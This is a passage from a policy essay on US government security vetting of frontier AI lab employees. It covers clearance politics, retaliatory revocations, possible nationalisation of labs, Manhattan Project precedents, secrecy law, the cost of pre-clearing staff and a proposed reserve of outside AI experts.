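Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Intercept that this type of infrastructure "always tends to undergo mission creep". By 2017, for example, Hawaii had decided to put gun owners into its Rap Back system. Utah's system would notify immigration enforcement whenever an immigrant with a driving licence acquired a criminal record. An FBI spokesperson said there were no formal limits on which groups could join.

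More recently, in April 2025, the IRS agreed to give immigration officers addresses that some taxpayers had supplied for a different purpose.

Spies may also want the vetting files on AI researchers, as similar records have been stolen before. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people, and American officials attributed the theft to China. In a smaller breach, the year after Robert Nelson lost his case, a thief took a NASA laptop with unencrypted personal information about thousands of workers, and Nelson received one of the agency's warning letters.

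Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in 2017 that no law stopped the FBI itself from finding new uses for what it collects. The FBI does forbid agencies that receive its criminal records to use them for an unrelated purpose. Its guide gives the example of a school board, which may not pass a teaching applicant's record to the board handling his liquor licence application. In California, an agency has five days after someone leaves the job to ask the state to stop the notices.

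A short legal limit on how long the government keeps monitoring records would probably protect staff better than any promise about how the records will be used. Officials cannot repurpose a file that they have deleted, and hackers cannot steal it. However, an investigator who later discovered a spy would have less history to work from.

### Could a president use vetting to punish a lab?

In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several law firms associated with his political opponents. The orders suspended the firms' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. Some firms made deals with the administration to avoid the sanctions, as States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman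 Godfrey sued.

All four firms won in the trial court. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates found that the administration had picked the firm because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed. Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided the last of the cases, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). By then, every judge to consider one of these orders had permanently blocked all of it, including the part on security clearances.

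Trump used the same power against a technology company. Chris Krebs ran the cyber defence agency CISA during the 2020 election and publicly rejected Trump's claims that it was stolen. In April 2025, Trump used the White House memo *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* to order agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held and suspend clearances at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Krebs soon resigned and told colleagues that "this is my fight, not the company's", according to The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’*.

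SentinelOne had fewer than ten employees with clearances, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*, so suspending them could do only limited direct damage. A frontier lab whose 400 weight custodians all needed government approval would be much more vulnerable. It might well part with an executive the president disliked, just as some law firms made deals rather than fight.

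#### The courts so far

In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of 15 people, including Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who has represented whistleblowers. That December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) blocked the order for Zaid but not for the other 14. Judge Amir Ali still allowed the government to revoke Zaid's clearance through its normal process for reasons unrelated to the order.

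The government appealed all five rulings. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop the law-firm appeals and then changed its mind, and the appeals court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The judges heard the cases on 14 May. The Texas Lawbook reported that the government's lawyer said courts could not review clearance denials even if they targeted all Asians. If the court accepted that argument, lawsuits could not stop even open racial discrimination in clearances.

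James Pearce, a lawyer who followed the argument, thought the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of a partial win, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. In June the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, still listed Zaid's appeal as awaiting a decision. In a similar case in April 2026, another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier discrimination complaints, Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports. The judges relied on *Egan*, the 1988 decision that limits court review of clearances.

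A defender of vetting can fairly say that a president has easier ways to hurt a lab. Without vetting anyone, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain and the Commerce Department cut off the company's foreign staff with a letter. Courts might also review advice about unclassified jobs more closely than they review clearances.

But retaliation through vetting could be much harder to detect. The law firms could show a judge a signed order that named them and gave the president's reasons. A lab could show only that five of its best engineers had received bad results, perhaps without explanations, and honest vetting could produce the same results. Judge Ali's ruling stops a revocation by presidential order, but an official with the same motive could still use the ordinary process.

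### What have civil-liberties groups said about AI staff?

None of the main American civil liberties groups appears to have published a position on government vetting of AI lab employees, including the offer of help in the June memorandum. The ACLU, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned about Rap Back in 2017, but their warnings concerned workers in general.

Their recent work on clearances is about lawyers. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of the law firms, has signatories from across the political spectrum, including the libertarian Cato Institute. In Zaid's case, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that courts can review retaliatory clearance decisions, and that such decisions discourage lawyers from taking politically sensitive clients. The groups would probably say much the same about an engineer who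 lost access to model weights for criticising the government. It is harder to guess how they would view a voluntary check that a lab requested and an employee accepted, and they have few details to object to until an agency publishes a scheme.

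## Should staff be cleared before nationalisation or classification?

Pre-clearing means giving people security clearances before they have any classified work, in case they need them later. The argument for pre-clearing staff at frontier labs is that it would avoid a delay. If the government took over a lab or classified its models, staff without clearances could no longer lawfully access those models, and a Top Secret investigation takes months. Most of the lab's researchers would be unable to continue their work in the meantime.

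That is a good reason to clear a small group of citizens who already have a defined part in a government plan, but a much weaker reason to clear a whole lab. The rules don't allow people to be cleared for work that may never exist, and clearing staff in advance would do almost nothing for foreign researchers.

### A government project by 2028?

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction of a government takeover of AI labs in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 work *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

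Aschenbrenner's main reason is security. He thinks no private company could protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. He also argues that chief executives should not command a technology as powerful as nuclear weapons, and that competing start-ups would take too many risks with it. He is confident that the alternative to a government project is worse, but not that such a project would handle those risks well.

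Aschenbrenner thinks the project could stop short of literal nationalisation, with the labs working for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, perhaps in a joint venture that they join more or less voluntarily. Their staff would face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and would work in a SCIF, a room built for handling intelligence secrets. He doesn't propose vetting anyone in advance, but he expects the government to act late and then very suddenly, as it did when covid arrived in 2020. That would not leave months for background investigations.

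The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has since taken up the idea and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Gladstone AI report that Arnold drew on. Gladstone believes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If so, a government takeover would bring some spies into the project, and officials would be reluctant to let staff keep working while awaiting clearance.

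Support for public control now comes from the left as well. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution prompts similar calls for central management. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacks Republicans for welcoming federal ownership stakes in private companies. A minority stake would probably not make a lab's weights government property, so it would not by itself let officials classify them.

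By early December 2026 the government had not taken over a lab. Its June export letter to Anthropic showed that it could disrupt a lab overnight, and officials with that power may feel less need to own one.

### How the Manhattan Project vetted its scientists

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a national AI project. University scientists had started the research before the Army took charge in 1942, so the Army had to vet people who already knew the secrets.

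By the spring of 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer was running the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, but Army security officers were still refusing to clear him because of his Communist friends and relatives. In July General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, ordered them to issue the clearance regardless of what they knew about him, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". The government withdrew the clearance in 1954, partly because of the same associations.

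Several of the Manhattan Project's most important scientists were foreigners. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi, an Italian, or Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, on secret work. Fermi led the team that achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, a year and a half before he became an American citizen. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, but the Secretary of War refused.

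The vetting also missed spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British team, and Groves relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. British intelligence had received a report in the 1930s that Fuchs was a Communist. Theodore Hall joined Los Alamos at 18, with little past to investigate. Both gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

A fair argument for pre-clearing is that Groves had to override his own security officers because the checks came too late, and that Oppenheimer's case would have been easier to judge before he became indispensable. But an early decision under strict rules might have excluded Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard and still let in Hall.

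The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required FBI investigations of people with access to nuclear secrets, but it let those the Army had already admitted keep their access while the FBI investigated them. A law that nationalised or classified AI work could include a similar transition period. That would remove much of the need to clear staff beforehand, although any spies already at the labs would keep their access during that period.

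### How private AI work could become classified

#### Contracts and ownership

A lab's contract to build a model for the Pentagon can let officials classify that one model. Nationalising the lab could let them classify everything it owned.

A president probably could not nationalise a lab alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners. A bill to buy or seize a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to pass unnoticed, so the staff would probably have some warning. They could have less warning of a joint venture of the kind Aschenbrenner describes, because the company and the Pentagon could negotiate in private.

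#### A "born secret" law for AI

Congress could instead copy the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them unless the government has declassified it. The Act covers private work too, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, without government money or documents, could not legally publish it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

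An AI version might cover the weights of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Unless Congress allowed a transition period, everyone who handled those weights would need approval from the day the law took effect.

Such a law would suit AI less well than it suited nuclear weapons. By 1946 the American government had paid for most of the existing knowledge about nuclear weapons and owned the plants that made the material for them. By contrast, companies and universities in many countries already know how to train large models, and some Chinese labs publish their weights. Secrecy would protect only what an American lab knew and others had not yet worked out.

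#### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies ask the Patent Office to put a secrecy order on an application if publishing it could harm national security. The inventor gets no patent while the order lasts and can face up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. Officials must review each order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, some on inventions made without government money.

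This power would cover little of what a frontier lab wants to protect, because companies usually keep weights and training methods as trade secrets rather than apply for patents on them. But the standard order forbids disclosure only to people who did not already know of the invention, so the original team can keep working on it, including members without clearances. A classification law for AI could treat existing staff the same way.

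### What the First Amendment allows

The government's attempts to control cryptography research in the 1970s show that research is much harder to keep secret when private researchers do it. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its members might break arms-export rules by publishing papers on encryption. The NSA said he had acted on his own. The Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman presented work at a conference that October in place of two of his students, to reduce their legal risk.

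The next year officials imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, one by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and the other by a group that included Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle. The officials withdrew both orders within months after protests. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers also concluded that requiring a licence to publish cryptographic ideas would probably violate the First Amendment.

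The government then tried offering money. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research. Adleman objected because he feared the agency could then classify his results.

In 1981 a group of academics and NSA representatives settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The AI labs' recent pause at the NSA's request is much closer to that arrangement than to a secrecy order. A clearance requirement would go further. Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, calls the proposed rules the toughest American curbs since the 1990s.

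Courts came closest to testing the born-secret rule in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The Department of Energy said the article contained restricted nuclear information. Judge Robert Warren barred publication because he thought a mistake in the magazine's favour could help to bring about nuclear war.

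The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine published Morland's article soon afterwards. No appeals court had ruled on the injunction, so it remains unclear whether the government can suppress a private citizen's independent work in this way. A lab's published explanation of a training method plainly counts as speech, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights do.

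A researcher who signed a nondisclosure agreement would be in a weaker position than Morland. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's approval. The government relied on the agreement he had signed when he joined, and did not claim that the book contained classified information.

A pre-cleared researcher would normally sign the government's agreement only when she first needed classified information, and she might not have to submit her writing for a review as broad as the one Snepp had agreed to. But a scheme that asked everyone to sign early could give the government some control over what staff published, even without a born-secret law. Lab staff should know what they are promising before they accept a clearance as a precaution.

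### Is a possible takeover a "foreseeable" need?

A lab's ordinary staff, at least, should probably not be cleared before nationalisation or classification. The White House's 1995 order requires a "demonstrated" as well as foreseeable need for access to classified information. An essay predicting a government project by 2028 does not demonstrate that a particular engineer will need access. A signed contract with a start date would, and a written emergency plan that named the engineer's role might. This is an inference from the order's wording, since no court seems to have considered clearances for a hypothetical nationalisation.

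A clearance without classified work would not last long either, because agencies must end access when the need for it ends. Someone who leaves cleared work can traditionally return without a full new investigation if the gap is under two years, and recent reforms aim to ease some returns after longer gaps. A researcher cleared in 2026 for a takeover in 2029 might therefore need a full new investigation. The government could keep her eligibility current through continuous vetting, but it would then be monitoring her for years for a takeover that might never happen.

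### What would the wait cost?

In its November 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, studied the related problem of how quickly the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis, such as the theft of a model's weights. It found that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to more than a year. Even the faster federal hiring procedures routinely take three to six months.

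These delays can be compared with the price of pre-clearing. Suppose a national project needs 300 researchers who cost $500,000 a year each and can do nothing useful while they wait. At roughly $6,900 a person, the full investigation priced earlier would cost about $2.1 million for the group. If the government doesn't pre-clear them, it pays for investigations only if a takeover happens, but it then pays for the idle time too. On average, pre-clearing saves money if the chance of a takeover while the clearances remain valid is higher than this:

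break-even chance = cost of clearances ÷ (cost of clearances + cost of idle time)

| How long would the researchers wait? | Cost of idle time | Break-even chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, if temporary clearances came quickly | $5.8 million | 26% |
| 82 days, the average for high-risk investigations in spring 2026 | $33.7 million | 6% |
| One year | $150 million | 1.4% |

On money alone, clearing staff in advance looks like a cheap precaution against a long wait. In an emergency, the lost time could matter far more than the salaries. Pre-clearing would be less useful if AI made investigations much faster.

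The calculation also assumes that officials know years ahead which 300 people they will need. AI researchers change employers often, and the best person to fix a model in 2028 may now be a student. The calculation leaves out the loss of privacy and the harm to innocent people whom an investigation would wrongly flag. Its least realistic assumption is that all 300 can get clearances.

### The researchers who could not be cleared

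If half of the 300 were foreign nationals, classification would remove about 150 people on the first day, however well the government had prepared. The main exception for non-citizens, the limited access authorisation, would help few of them. Under the 1995 order, it covers a specific project, so an agency could hardly issue one before the project existed. Investigators must also be able to examine the person's previous ten years, and the person may see only information that the United States would release to their home country.

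A British researcher might meet those conditions, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly would not. Becoming a citizen usually takes years, and a special law that speeds this up for people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence is limited to five people a year.

Pre-clearing could harm foreign staff even if the government never took over the lab. A lab that knew which employees could join a secret project might give those employees the most important work, which could be illegal discrimination if no law or contract required it. Some foreign researchers would leave before anyone asked them to.

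The government could lose fewer researchers by classifying less. A small cleared team might handle military versions of a model and the intelligence reports used to train them, while a team of cleared and uncleared staff continued the general research. The general research would be less well protected, but a national project might produce little of value if it lost half its researchers.

### Could preparation make a takeover likelier?

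Clearing staff in advance could make nationalisation more likely. One practical argument against nationalising a lab is that staff without clearances could not keep working. Pre-clearing would weaken that argument and give officials a list of the people they needed, which might make it easier for an undecided president to order a takeover. Someone who agrees with Thierer that the government should not control AI would have good reason to oppose even voluntary pre-clearing.

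Foreign governments might also react. If Beijing learned that American agencies were clearing hundreds of researchers at private labs, it could reasonably suspect a secret military programme and speed up its own, which would make the emergency the United States was preparing for more likely.

The effect is easy to exaggerate, though. A government that believed a lab was about to produce a decisive weapon would probably act whether or not the staff had clearances, as Groves did with Oppenheimer. The lack of any scheme to vet the affected staff did not prevent the export letter to Anthropic, and may have made that intervention cruder. Clearing 30 people for a defined emergency role would also send a much weaker signal than clearing 3,000.

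### Faster ways to get people working

Interim clearances are the obvious alternative to clearing staff in advance, because they let people work while their investigations continue. The Institute for Law & AI recommends using them more, adding investigators, and improving how agencies recognise each other's clearances. It also suggests considering past drug use over a shorter period, since current standards may exclude or deter many people in Silicon Valley.

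Interim clearances have limits that would matter in a takeover. Under the industrial security rules, an interim Secret clearance does not cover restricted nuclear information or the government's communications security material. If Congress modelled an AI secrecy law on the Atomic Energy Act and kept that limit, an interim clearance might not give researchers access to the files they needed. Early checks are also most likely to miss a spy with a clean record, which is the threat Gladstone worries about.

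In an emergency, the White House's 2009 classification order lets an agency head share classified information with people who are not eligible for it, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must share as little as possible. An uncleared engineer, even a foreign national, could therefore help to stop an attack that used her lab's model. The exception could cover a few days of urgent help but not a permanent research project.

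The institute also suggests standby contracts, under which experts stay on a retainer and start work as soon as the government calls. These could solve part of the legal problem with pre-clearing. A contract that required ten named engineers to handle classified information within 48 hours of a model theft would give them a much better claim to a foreseeable need than a general fear of nationalisation would. The government would also know who the engineers were, and they would know what they had agreed to do.

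A lab could prepare without government help. Staff who might join a classified project could list their old addresses, foreign trips and references and keep the list themselves. If a takeover came, they could submit the government's questionnaire within a day or two. That would save less time than clearing them in advance, but no agency would hold a file on people it never needed.

### The reserve of outside experts

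A standing reserve is the most ambitious of the institute's six recommendations. Members would already have clearances, train together and serve in government for short periods as special government employees, a status for temporary staff. They would have job protections like those of military reservists. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposed a similar "Tech Force Reserve" in March, so that experts could help without interrupting their private careers.

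In section 5(b) of the June memorandum, the White House gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. OPM could meet that deadline just by starting work, and no reserve appears to be operating yet.

The clearest sign of progress was a draft recruitment site that OPM briefly published on 1 December, in what it said was a staff error. The site sought technology workers who would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, for example on where advanced models fail (Wolfram, 2026, *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, citing reporting by The Washington Sun).

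Applicants to the reserve would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold a clearance, the reserve would exclude most lab staff and only list people the government has already vetted. If OPM would sponsor new clearances, the reserve could become the first real scheme for pre-clearing AI researchers. Reservists would have a government role, so the requirement for a foreseeable need would be easier to meet.

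The Army has tried something similar on a very small scale. In June 2025 it made four technology executives, including OpenAI's Kevin Weil and Meta's Andrew Bosworth, part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Officers generally have to qualify for at least a Secret clearance, so these men had a reason to be vetted that didn't depend on their companies' contracts.

OPM may struggle to build a large reserve quickly. Its separate Tech Force, which recruits engineers for full-time government jobs, had about 500 people in November, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Conflicts of interest are another obstacle, because many lab employees own shares or options in their companies and are unlikely to sell them for a few weeks of public service. Dan Meyer, a lawyer quoted by Wolfram, said of unpaid government roles,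 "It has been tried, and it has been difficult."

Officials said that reservists would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. The rule is a sensible guard against self-dealing, but it would stop an Anthropic engineer from helping with a crisis at Anthropic, however well she knew the model. The reserve could supply experts to question a lab's account of an emergency or to help a military command whose AI had failed, but not the people needed to run a lab after a government takeover, because most of them would already work there.
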